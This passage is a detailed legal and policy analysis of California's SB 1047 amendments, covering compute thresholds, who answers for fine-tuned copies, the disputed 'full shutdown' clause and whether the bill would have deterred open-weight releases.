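New York's legislature first copied SB 1047's two tests and added a rule that a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act's main tests into line with California's.

SB 53 partly deals with reasoning models, because it counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. It doesn't count compute used for inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of such rules, points out that the EU's threshold doesn't either, but still judges compute thresholds useful for a first screening.

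SB 53 is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but the final version only requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes each year.

The EU's law, passed before the veto, is more flexible. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but its developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can designate a model below it based on other evidence, such as test results and the number of users. The California law that Newsom signed a year after the veto gives regulators no power to designate models below its threshold, so it doesn't cover the kind of small, specialised model he described in his veto message.

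## Who answers for a modified copy

A company that publishes a model's weights can't know who will fine-tune them, or for what. SB 1047 therefore had to distinguish a covered model derivative, for which the original developer stayed responsible, from a new covered model, for which the fine-tuner was responsible. The bill at first set no limit on how far a derivative could depart from the original. Legislators then set three different limits between June and August 2024.

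### No limit at all

The bill's 16 May text defined a derivative as any modified or unmodified copy of a model, or a combination of a model with other software. The marked-up June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) shows that the only exception was a model trained entirely independently. Most of the bill's duties applied only to developers of non-derivative models.

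In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, the blogger Scott Alexander answered the complaint that the bill would make it too expensive to modify open-weight models. He wrote that once the original developer had done its tests, third parties could retrain and fine-tune the model as they liked.

Suppose a company took a published model trained with 10^26 operations and trained it with 10^27 more. The result would be mostly the company's own work but would still count as a derivative. The company would avoid most of the bill's duties, while the original developer would have to guard against misuse of a model it had never seen. If the published model was too small and weak to be covered, its developer would have no duties either, so on a literal reading nobody would be responsible for the much larger model built on it.

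Brookings counts this among the bill's real problems rather than its imagined ones. Alexander conceded that the wording was vague and probably needed clarifying, but he thought the situation would be unusual, since anybody with tens of millions of dollars of compute should probably train their own model. He seems to underestimate the problem, because starting from published weights saves the cost of the original training, and the exemption would have given companies another reason to do it.

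### A quarter of the original compute

On 5 June the legislature amended the bill so that a model no longer counted as a derivative if someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. Mowshowitz, who had suggested much the same rule, called it "The Big Fix". He reasoned that whoever did most of the work should bear the consequences. He rejected the idea that fine-tuning, however little, should release the original developer from responsibility, because a developer can easily add safety precautions that the next person can trivially undo.

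Fine-tuners could apply the rule only if they knew how much compute the original model took to train, which companies often keep secret. The bill therefore required developers who let others fine-tune their models to give them enough information to do the calculation.

The amendment defined when a model stopped being a derivative, but didn't specify whether the original training then counted towards the 10^26 operations and $100 million required for the new model to be covered. If that training didn't count, a company could exceed the 25% limit and still have no duties.

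### Copying one's own model

In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model and call the copy exempt. The loophole existed because the 5 June text didn't require a derivative to belong to somebody else. Making such a copy would hardly have been unusual, since a company that serves a model to many customers already runs many copies of it.

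Copying a model to escape the bill's duties might have achieved less than the committee feared. Copying a finished model could not cancel duties that applied before training, such as writing the safety protocol. A court could also have rejected the argument for exemption from the duties before release, because those fell on the developer of "the nonderivative version" of the model and included safeguards against harm from derivatives. But the exemption's wording left room for the argument until the committee rewrote it.

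### A fixed number of operations

The committee's rewrite, published on 20 June, also replaced the percentage with a fixed amount. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations now created a new covered model, and the definition of "developer" expressly included anyone who did this fine-tuning. That settled the question left open on 5 June, and fine-tuners no longer needed to know how much compute had been used to train the original model.

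The costs below assume the same chip as before, at $2 a chip-hour.

| Text | When the fine-tuner becomes responsible | Cost for a 10^26 original | Cost for a 10^27 original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Never | No limit | No limit |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute | $35 million | $347 million |
| 20 June and 3 July | From 3 × 10^25 operations | $42 million | $42 million |
| Final text | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million | $42 million | $42 million |

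For a model just above the bill's main threshold, the change made little difference. For larger models, it made fine-tuners responsible after adding a much smaller share of the original compute. Someone who added 3% to the compute of a model trained with 10^27 operations would have become the developer of the modified copy. That is hard to reconcile with Mowshowitz's principle that whoever did most of the work should be responsible.

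### The committee's tokens

The privacy committee worried instead that the bill set too high a compute threshold for shifting responsibility to whoever fine-tuned a model. The original developer had to answer for its model even after strangers had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original compute, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

Its example was the gap between GPT-4's 13 trillion training tokens, a figure from a leak posted on Twitter in July 2023, and the roughly 200,000 tokens at which fine-tuning starts to change behaviour. The 200,000 figure is based on a hundred training examples of about 2,048 tokens each.

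Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the comparison can be put in the bill's own units. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations, by 13 trillion tokens gives about 1.5 × 10^12 operations per token, and hence

200,000 × 1.5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^17 operations.

That much computation would take one H100 about thirteen minutes and cost 43 cents at $2 an hour, though in practice a model of this size needs several chips at once. The legal threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, was a hundred million times higher. Reaching it by fine-tuning GPT-4 would have taken nearly 20 trillion tokens, about 50% more than the leaked figure for all of the model's original training. Even if the leak were wrong by a factor of ten, behaviour would still change at a tiny fraction of the threshold.

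A change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, though. A hundred examples might teach a model to answer in a different tone. Alexander distinguished between a model's "character", which third parties can easily change, and its "fundamental intelligence", which takes far more compute to improve. A small amount of fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals, but any dangerous capability then comes from the original training. That is a good argument for keeping the original developer responsible, but it is weaker when a fine-tuner adds a dangerous skill that the original lacked. The August amendments partly addressed this, since the final text excluded harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model did not cause or materially enable.

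Setting the fine-tuning threshold at the point where a model's behaviour starts to change would not have solved the problem either. A student who had spent 43 cents on fine-tuning would have become the developer of a covered model, required to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor. The committee instead gave the Frontier Model Division the power to revise the threshold from 2027, when there might be better evidence about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

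### Andreessen Horowitz on modification "in any way"

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in a letter of 2 August that, in practice, anyone with access to a covered model who "modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. LegiScan's list of versions confirms that the 3 July version of the bill was current at the time.

The firm started from the correct observation that a startup that connected a covered model to a search engine, or built it into an app, would have produced a derivative. Derivatives included copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", and the bill set no minimum compute or spending for those modifications. Foley & Lardner listed the same category in July.

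The firm's next step was a misreading. The bill placed the duties concerning derivatives on developers, which since 20 June had meant anyone who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one with enough compute. Connecting a model to a search engine is neither. The lack of a minimum therefore had the opposite effect to the one the firm described, because no amount of modification other than fine-tuning could make a startup a developer.

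The claim would have been slightly easier to defend in early June, when the bill defined a "developer" as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model. But even that definition excluded end users and people building applications on someone else's model, and the bill at the time exempted derivatives from most duties.

In its letter, the firm counted three existing models above the threshold (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-4), but it compared their total training compute with a limit meant for fine-tuning. To cross that limit, someone would have had to start with a model already trained with more than 10^26 operations and fine-tune it with about as much compute as Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B. No such starting model existed, so the correct count was zero. Even by the firm's own method, GPT-4's inclusion is doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that its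 training took fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm then used the count to predict that the number of covered models would at least triple within the year.

The firm was right, however, that the July text had no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, and Orrick's summary of 19 July shows the same gap. Brookings quoted the firm's sentence that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" as a misrepresentation, and blamed it on a misunderstanding of the word "developer". That explanation fits the claim about modification "in any way", which Brookings didn't quote. The sentence it did quote accurately described the fine-tuning clause in August, but was outdated when Brookings published its article in late September.

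### The $10 million floor

Legislators added the missing minimum later in August. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* called it a "permanent" threshold that would further protect open-source work. Like the $100 million threshold, it was permanent in that the state agency could not change it.

At 2024 prices, the $10 million cost floor had no effect, because fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about four times that much. Chip prices would have had to fall to 48 cents an hour before the floor made a difference. It would also have mattered if the agency had later lowered the compute threshold, because fine-tuners spending less than $10 million would still not have been responsible for the modified model.

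In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz correctly said that the law would not apply to anyone who was neither training a $100 million model nor spending $10 million on fine-tuning one, apart from some whistleblower rules and the duties of those renting out very large computing clusters. But spending over $10 million on fine-tuning was not enough to make a company a developer, because the fine-tuning also had to meet a compute test. Brookings left out this test when it described the bill as covering models altered by fine-tuning "for over $10 million". At $2 a chip-hour, a company could have spent $30 million on fine-tuning without using enough compute to become a developer.

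The amendment also introduced a drafting error. In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $500 is not a derivative, because the fine-tuning cost too little, and it isn't a newly created covered model either. The legal blog Inside Global Tech misstated the clause, writing that a fine-tuned derivative needed at least 3 × 10^25 operations, when the bill sets that number as a maximum.

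Legislators almost certainly did not mean to leave out cheap fine-tuning, which is the most common kind. Other provisions would have limited the effect of this omission. The bill required the developer's safety protocol to explain how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which it defined to include fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

### A hobbyist, a startup and a laboratory

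Suppose a company has published the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $278 million, and the final text of SB 1047 is in force.

A hobbyist rents eight chips for a weekend to make the model write better poetry. This costs about $770 and uses 5.5 × 10^20 operations, less than a fifty-thousandth of the fine-tuning threshold. The hobbyist has no duties under the bill, though ordinary law still applies. The company that trained the model should have considered this kind of modification in its tests before releasing the weights.

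A startup spends $5 million on fine-tuning the model to do legal research. That is half the cost threshold and, at $2 a chip-hour, buys 3.6 × 10^24 operations, about an eighth of the compute threshold. The startup isn't a developer under the final text, and it would not have been one under the May, June or July texts either. If a chip-hour cost 20 cents, the same $5 million would buy 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and the startup would be a developer under the July text but not under the final one.

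A laboratory spends $50 million on fine-tuning the model to improve its programming. At $2 a chip-hour, this buys 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which passes both tests, so the laboratory becomes the developer of a new covered model. It must have its own safety protocol and means of shutdown in place before the fine-tuning starts, and later it must test the result and pay for audits. Under the rule of 5 June, it would have stayed below the threshold because it added only 18% to the original compute. Above $2.40 a chip-hour, $50 million buys fewer than 3 × 10^25 operations, and the fine-tuned model remains a derivative for which the original company is responsible. Even below that price, the original company keeps some responsibility, because its protocol had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model that could cause critical harm.

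## The shutdown clause and the claim that it banned open-weight models

SB 1047 also required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Opponents argued that this made it illegal to publish a covered model's weights, because the developer would have to be able to shut down every copy, and nobody can shut down a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

Wiener accepted that developers have no control over downloaded weights. The dispute was over whether the bill required developers to control every copy, which depended on its definition of full shutdown. The California Legislature rewrote that definition three times, on 5 June, on 20 June and in August 2024.

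The argument also assumes that a developer had to keep the ability to shut a model down after releasing it, although the bill listed that ability as something to set up before training. The assumption is reasonable because the developer's safety protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, which would make little sense if the developer could give up the ability at release.

Even if the argument was sound, it applied only to covered models, and no open-weight model in 2024 was large enough to be covered. The example in the table below is therefore a hypothetical future model that is large enough and whose weights Meta has published. The table shows who would have had to be able to shut down a copy of the model in each of three places.

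| Text | What full shutdown meant stopping | Meta's servers | A customer's rented cloud | A stranger's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February to 16 May | The model, its copies and derivatives, on machines held by "a person" | Meta | Meta, read literally | Meta, read literally |
| 5 June | The same, on machines held by the developer or by a computing cluster's operator, except under some licences | Meta | The operator, for very large customers; perhaps also Meta | Nobody |
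| 20 June and 3 July | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Meta | The operator, for very large customers; also Meta, on the opponents' reading | Nobody; or Meta, on the opponents' reading |
| August | Training, and covered models and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Meta | The operator, for very large customers | Nobody |

Cloud machines that Meta itself rented would have counted as Meta's own under every version of the definitions. Those used until 20 June included computers "remotely provided by agreement", and the later ones depended on who controlled the model.

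### Computers held by "a person"

As Wiener introduced it, SB 1047 defined full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer "within custody, control, or possession of a person". The Legislature kept this wording in April, and it remained in the bill until 5 June. Since a "person" could be any private individual or organisation, the definition, read literally, required Meta to be able to stop its model on any privately held computer.

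A more generous reading takes "a person" to mean the developer who had the duty. Read literally, the phrase excluded only computers held by governments, which would be an odd thing for a legislator to want. Wiener later took the generous view, writing that "we believe" the bill had never required developers to keep shutdown control over derivatives no longer in their possession. But the literal reading was at least as good as his, because the same text required developers to prevent weights from escaping "the developer's custody", so its drafters could have named the developer here too.

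Brookings was therefore wrong to write, in an article about other people's misreadings of the bill, that earlier versions had "unambiguously required developer control of the model". The error concerns the months when opponents' case was strongest.

One of those opponents was the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and researchers that promotes open AI development. Its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* is undated, but it discusses the limited duty exemption, added on 16 April, and the performance test, removed on 5 June. The group described the shutdown duty as covering a model "and all derivative models", pointed out that developers lose control of a model once a third party downloads it, and asked how anyone could comply. This was a defensible reading of the spring text. The group's suggestion that the bill "seems intended to freeze open-source AI development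 at the 2024 level" was less well supported, because it offered no evidence about anyone's intentions.

The spring text left one way to publish a covered model. The shutdown duty lasted only until the model qualified for the limited duty exemption (in the original bill, for a "positive safety determination"). A developer could have kept the ability to shut the model down while training and testing it, found no hazardous capability, claimed the exemption and then released the weights.

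The AI Alliance knew about this exemption but thought that few models, if any, would ever qualify, for two reasons. The first was that developers had to decide before training. This was only partly true, because the bill gave them another chance after testing the finished model. The second was that a capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. This was correct, and it was a serious obstacle for open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. So in the spring, the shutdown clause could reasonably be read as banning the open release only of covered models that failed to qualify for the exemption.

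### Cloud operators and an obscure exclusion

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster". The shutdown definition then no longer covered computers belonging to people other than the developer, unless they operated a computing cluster. To meet the bill's definition, a cluster would have needed at least about 100,000 H100 chips running at their rated maximum speed, or fewer if lower-precision arithmetic counts.

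The definition still covered large cloud companies. If a customer downloaded Meta's model and ran it in a big enough data centre, Meta could, on a literal reading, have needed the power to stop it there. The definition probably mentioned both developers and cluster operators because the bill used the term "full shutdown" for a separate duty on each. A sympathetic court could have decided that each had to stop only its own machines. But the same amendment limited the reporting of safety incidents to derivatives held by "the developer", with no mention of clusters, which made the broader wording for shutdown look deliberate.

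The legislature also added an exclusion for open-weight models, though the legal wording makes it hard to recognise. Full shutdown did not include stopping a model obtained under a licence that was neither granted "on a discretionary basis" nor separately negotiated. Most open-weight licences fit that description, because they offer everyone the same terms and the publisher doesn't choose who may accept them.

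Oddly, the exclusion would apply if Meta posted its weights for everyone, but not if it gave them only to researchers it had vetted, because it would then be using its discretion. In that case, Meta might have to be able to stop the researchers' copies on a large cloud. It was also unclear whether the exclusion protected fine-tuned copies, since it mentioned only "a covered model", while the rest of the definition listed derivatives separately.

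CalChamber rightly complained that the exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret", but it misquoted the one it gave as an example. In the passage that the privacy committee reproduced, CalChamber described a licence "not created by the licensor". The bill's word was "granted", and CalChamber ended its description before the words about discretion that gave the clause its meaning.

CalChamber mainly claimed that developers had to build shutdown capabilities "into their models". No version of the bill required that. Developers had to be able to stop the model but could choose how. CalChamber's objection was still defensible under the 5 June text as a warning about copies on large clouds, but much less so than the AI Alliance's objection had been in May.

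### The June list and "crystal clear"

The privacy committee called the shutdown requirement "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community" and replaced the definition of full shutdown. From 20 June, the term meant stopping the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". The new definition dropped the obscure licence exclusion and the reference to cluster operators, who got a separate, differently worded duty.

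The committee said that its list left out derivatives beyond the developer's control. It also said that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control", and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

The middle item caused the trouble because the drafters wrote "controlled by a developer" after derivatives but not after "a covered model". A reader could conclude that Meta had to be able to stop the model itself wherever it ran. Courts often presume that legislators who put a condition on one item and leave it off another did so on purpose.

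The committee's best defence is its rewritten definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model". A copy that a stranger downloads is therefore a derivative that the developer doesn't control, so it falls outside the definition of full shutdown. On this reading, "a covered model" means the original in the developer's hands.

That isn't conclusive, because an exact copy of a covered model also fits the definition of a covered model, which is an AI model trained with enough compute at sufficient cost. But the opponents' reading leads to an absurd result. Meta would have to be able to shut down a stranger's unmodified copy, but would lose that duty as soon as the stranger connected the copy to a search engine, because the copy would then be a modified derivative outside Meta's control.

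A strictly literal reading would also have helped developers in a way that opponents didn't mention. The bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping "any of the following", so a developer could have argued that being able to stop training was enough. Anyone who reads the middle item of the list literally should also read those opening words literally. The committee's reading was better, but the text also allowed the literal one.

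Its assurance about downloaded models was sound in practice. Whoever holds the weights chooses the software that runs them, so a developer could hardly have made a shutdown switch in an open-weight model "immutable". The assurance that developers had to be able to stop only models they controlled matched the committee's intent but somewhat overstated what the committee's text said.

Wiener went further in a letter of 1 July, when the 20 June text was current. He wrote that the recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown requirement did not apply once a model had left a developer's possession. His reading was the better one, but the text was not crystal clear, because readers had to compare two definitions to reach that reading and one of the three items on the list had no limit.

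Wiener was answering Y Combinator, which had written that the kill switch and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban" on open-source AI development. The words "could" and "de facto" make this a forecast, which a definition cannot refute. The part about the kill switch was defensible under either of the June texts, though weakly supported. The part about safety evaluations raises the separate question of whether the bill's other duties would have discouraged companies from publishing weights. Near the start of his letter, Wiener listed as false the claim that SB 1047 "will effectively ban open source releases." That claim is blunter than the sentence he quoted from Y Combinator, although he may have had other statements in mind.

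### Andreessen Horowitz and Fei-Fei Li

Andreessen Horowitz pointed out the gap in the list in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm said that the shutdown requirements applied to every covered model, "whether in the control of the developer or not", but to derivatives only if they were under a developer's control. The version of the bill current at the time, which the California Legislature had published on 3 July, still had the wording of 20 June. The firm described that wording accurately, and this was one of the strongest points in its letter.

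The firm's letter did leave out the counterargument. Elsewhere, it quoted the second item in the definition of a derivative, which covers modifications other than fine-tuning, but not the first item, immediately above it, which makes an unmodified copy a derivative. The firm's reading was defensible, but the firm presented it as the only possible one, much as Wiener had done with the opposite reading a month earlier.

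Fei-Fei Li made a similar argument in her August essay. According to Brookings, she claimed that the kill switch would kill open-source AI because developers can't control models after releasing them. Brookings treated most of the opponents' claims it discussed as misrepresentations, but called this one "more ambiguous". The amendment of 20 June, which preceded Li's essay, had limited the duty to derivatives under a developer's control, including unmodified copies, which weakened her claim. But it also applied the duty to "a covered model" without qualification, which supported her claim. Brookings concluded that the tension between the two phrases could have caused confusion.

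That is a fair assessment of the wording, but Li's conclusion was much broader than the wording could support. Even on the reading most favourable to her, the clause would have prevented the open release only of models above the bill's thresholds. Every open-weight model available that August was below them and would have remained legal to publish, download and modify. Any estimate of how much open-source AI would have suffered without larger new models is a forecast that depends on how heavily smaller projects rely on them.

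### Would every model need a switch?

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the clause would "effectively" require a kill switch in all models, because developers would need the shutdown capability before training, when they can't practically know whether a model will be covered. This argument doesn't depend on the missing words.

For most developers this was plainly wrong under the July text. The bill calculated the cost of compute at market prices "at the start of training", so a developer could work it out in advance. The number of operations depends on how many chips the developer uses and for how long, which it has to plan anyway. Suppose a company books 16,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the run will use

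16,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) = 5 × 10^25 operations,

which is half the threshold. The company would have to double the length of the run to create a covered model, and nobody does that by accident. A developer planning to stop just below 10^26 operations might be unsure, and would be wise to prepare for a shutdown in case it decided to extend the run. A startup with a budget of a few million dollars would have nothing to wonder about.

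The objection would have been stronger in the spring, when the bill still had its performance test. The bill's April text didn't name the benchmarks for that test, so a company using a new, more efficient training method might have struggled to predict whether its model would qualify. But the test had been removed two months before Andreessen Horowitz sent its letter.

### The switch as a security hole

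Andreessen Horowitz also warned that bad actors could exploit a kill switch "as easily as regulators", and compared it to a backdoor in encryption. A hidden command that stopped every copy of a developer's model would be a serious risk, because an attacker who learned the command could shut down the model at every hospital or bank that relied on it.

But the bill didn't require such a command. The privacy committee wrote that its new definition let developers build the shutdown capability "into hardware used to train or run a model, rather than the model itself". The definition doesn't mention hardware, but the committee's inference is fair because the definition says only that the model stops operating, not how. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop it by cutting power to the machines or ending the program. To comply, such a company would mostly need to keep track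 of where all its copies are and make sure staff can stop them quickly.

Even then, a system that lets a few employees stop everything at once is an attractive target for an intruder or a disgruntled insider. But large data centres already have such systems, and misusing one causes an outage rather than exposing people's secrets, as a backdoor in encryption does.

The security objection is also hard to reconcile with the firm's claim that the duty extended to copies outside the developer's control. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them with software that ignores the developer's commands. If the duty had covered such copies, a built-in switch would usually have failed to satisfy it, and developers would have faced an impossible demand rather than a choice between obeying the law and keeping their models secure.

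The label "kill switch" added to this confusion because it suggests a device inside the model. Wiener called the label "evocative but misleading". His own phrase, "emergency shutdown provision", was a little misleading too, since developers needed the capability whether or not there was an emergency. Opponents used "kill switch", and so did Brookings, which put it in quotation marks when describing the duty in the final bill.

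### Who could turn off a rented machine

The bill did require one kind of shutdown switch for other people's models, but cloud companies would have controlled it. Foley & Lardner explained in July that when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator of the computing cluster had to be able to shut down the resources the customer used to train or operate models.

Ordinary users of open-weight models would not have come close to triggering the duty. Someone renting eight H100 chips to run a downloaded model would need about a thousand years to perform 10^26 operations. The cloud company would have had to be able to turn off the machines of any customer large enough to trigger the duty, whether the model on them came from Meta or from the customer. Meta would have had no role in the shutdown, at least on the better reading of the June text.

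The duty survived the August amendments. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, a report on the passed bill, describes it as a requirement to be able to shut down resources running models under customers' control. The bill gave this duty to the companies that owned the machines, but the report assigns the duties in this part of the bill to developers. That mistake could revive the fear that Meta would have to turn off its users' machines.

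A court could also have ordered a full shutdown. Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups might suddenly lose a model they relied on if the Attorney General had it shut down. The worry was reasonable for a startup that paid to use a model on the developer's servers. In June, however, the privacy committee had said that courts could issue such orders only in response to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A startup running downloaded weights on its own computers would have been better protected, because an order against the developer would not have stopped its copy.

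### The August correction

In August the California Legislature added the missing words about control, so that the final definition of a shutdown covered "a covered model controlled by a developer" as well as derivatives controlled by a developer. Legislators also replaced "any of the following" with "all of the following", which ended the argument that being able to stop training was enough. After these changes, it was a misreading to claim that a developer had to be able to shut down copies controlled by other people.

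The amendments would also have required a developer to consider, before shutting a model down, whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither side had said much about this danger. If a power company used the model to manage its grid, for instance, an abrupt shutdown might cause some of the damage the bill was meant to prevent.

One small flaw remained, because the drafters wrote "a developer" where they evidently meant "the developer". If another laboratory with its own covered model ran Meta's weights, that copy would be "controlled by a developer", and the clause, read literally, would require Meta to be able to shut it down. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, but the drafters had made the same kind of mistake with "a person" in February.

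Accountable AI's *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a blog post in favour of the bill, correctly says that Meta would not have to shut down versions of its model that other people ran, but it gets the bill's text wrong. The post mentions the $10 million fine-tuning threshold, so it dates from after the August amendments. Yet it supports its conclusion by quoting a phrase from the original definition, about computers "within custody, control, or possession", and adding the words "of the developer". In the original, the next words were "of a person". The post also calls the original shutdown language "incompatible with open models", which is much closer to the AI Alliance's argument that spring than to Wiener's account of the bill's history.

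Legislators were more cautious the next year. In its analysis of amendments to SB 53, Wiener's successor bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill would require developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. It added that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require them to keep that ability.

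## Whether the remaining duties would have deterred open release

Even if everyone had agreed that Meta need not be able to shut down copies of its model on other people's computers, Meta would still have had to consider how other people might modify a covered model before it published the weights. The bill prohibited publication if too much risk remained.

Some opponents said SB 1047 would ban large open-weight models. Others said it would leave companies so unsure of the law that they would withhold even safe models. Supporters replied that the bill would stop only the release of dangerous models.

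Not all opponents claimed that the bill would ban open-source models. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* conceded that no existing open-source model would become illegal, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener that they supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to protect the open-source community.

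### Safeguards, the release prohibition and attribution

The 5 June text of SB 1047 required "reasonable safeguards" to prevent people from causing critical harm with a model or its derivatives. It also required developers to review their safeguards periodically, as far as reasonably necessary to ensure that users "cannot remove or bypass" them. This would have been very hard for developers who published weights, because anyone with a copy of the model could cheaply remove its safeguards.

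Both sides relied on the fact that safeguards can be removed from an openly released model. Opponents argued that developers therefore could not promise anything about derivatives, so a duty to protect against them amounted to a ban on open release. Supporters argued that a developer's last chance to prevent harm was before release, so it should test what the model can do without safeguards.

The bill's final text dropped the words about removing or bypassing safeguards. It required developers to take reasonable care to put "appropriate safeguards" in place, and their tests still had to consider later modifications. Meta could have tested copies that its own staff had fine-tuned to misbehave. It could also have left dangerous material out of the training data, so that a fine-tuner had less to recover, or offered the model only on its own servers. After publishing the weights, it could not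 have monitored what people asked the model, suspended their accounts or fixed the copies they had downloaded.

The release prohibition applied if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The bill left courts to interpret "unreasonable". The prohibition covered public as well as commercial use, so it included models given away for free. Mondaq's *California Dreamin'* describes much the same rule in the July text. Meta could therefore have published a covered model if it had taken the required precautions and no unreasonable risk remained. But it could not have relied on the model's trained refusals if removing them exposed, say, a rare ability to attack power grids.

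The 5 June text also required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that critical harms could be attributed to the model "and any user responsible". JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, an overview for developers, suggests that this duty could require companies to retain data about a model's actions. A company can keep logs when it runs a model on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights, it has no logs from other people's computers and usually can't identify the user.

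The final text no longer mentioned users. It required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that actions and harms could be attributed to the model and its derivatives. Meta could have tried to build a statistical watermark into the model's writing, or kept records that would help it recognise an altered copy of its weights. It could not have stopped other people from removing the watermark, but because of the two qualifications, it probably wouldn't have had to. Mowshowitz correctly said that the bill didn't require perfect attribution, but he described the duty as tracing a model's actions to the developer, when the text required tracing them to the model.

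### The argument that safety belongs to the application

Some critics thought these duties were misplaced because nobody can judge a model's safety apart from its use. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) gave the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email's text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and only the linked page makes it malicious. The model has no access to that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, in tools such as email scanners.

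After the Senate vote in May, Andrew Ng applied this argument to SB 1047 in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and inspecting the motor doesn't reveal whether the blender is safe. Ng wrote that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small for most purposes.

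Ng cited Narayanan and Kapoor, but his claim that safety is a property of applications was broader than theirs. They allowed for exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, and thought testing models gave useful early warning of what attackers could do. SB 1047's tests could have provided some of that warning. The imaginary motor law was also harsher than the bill, which did not make developers liable for every harmful use.

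Jeremy Howard's essay for the research company Answer.AI, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), turned the argument into a proposal for redrafting the bill. Howard distinguished *release*, giving others the weights and code, from *deployment*, running a system that uses them. Weights are a list of numbers, he argued, and do nothing until someone connects them to inputs and outputs. He wanted legislators to leave release alone and regulate deployed systems, including those a company uses internally. Under his proposal, the compute of all the models in a system would count towards the threshold. Howard thought rules about release would spare companies such as OpenAI, which mostly deploy models without releasing them, and burden open developers.

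Howard argued that models are neither safe nor unsafe, and gave as evidence a version of Qwen 2, a Chinese open-weight model. The original model's answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the Chinese government's position. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and its answers changed completely. Howard concluded that because anyone can adapt a model to any purpose, nobody could release one if they first had to show that it was safe.

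That conclusion rests on a misreading of the bill. The 5 June text, current when Howard published his essay on 17 June, required "reasonable assurance" about certain hazardous capabilities and specified that this did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Fine-tuning a model to answer differently about Taiwan doesn't show that the model can be fine-tuned to help cause mass casualties.

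Howard also argued that the bill covered almost no large models. The bill defined an "artificial intelligence model" as a system whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", and he thought that a raw model trained only to predict missing words didn't qualify. His reading was weak because a person can act on the words a model produces. In a later update, he reported learning from the Assembly privacy committee that the drafters had meant the definition for systems. The final text applied a similar definition to "artificial intelligence" in general, but kept the duties on models.

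### One model in two products, and one skill in every product

A model that is good at reading documents and following instructions could answer refund questions for a shop. A power company could connect the same model to its grid controls and let it act unsupervised, so a misunderstood instruction could black out a city. Tests of the weights alone could not distinguish the two products, and the power company knows far more about its grid than the model's developer does. In this case, Howard and Ng are right that a rule about the application would work better.

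SB 1047 only partly allowed for such cases. It excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the software's ability to cause the harm. A model that controlled the grid might well have contributed materially, so its developer could still have had to defend its precautions.

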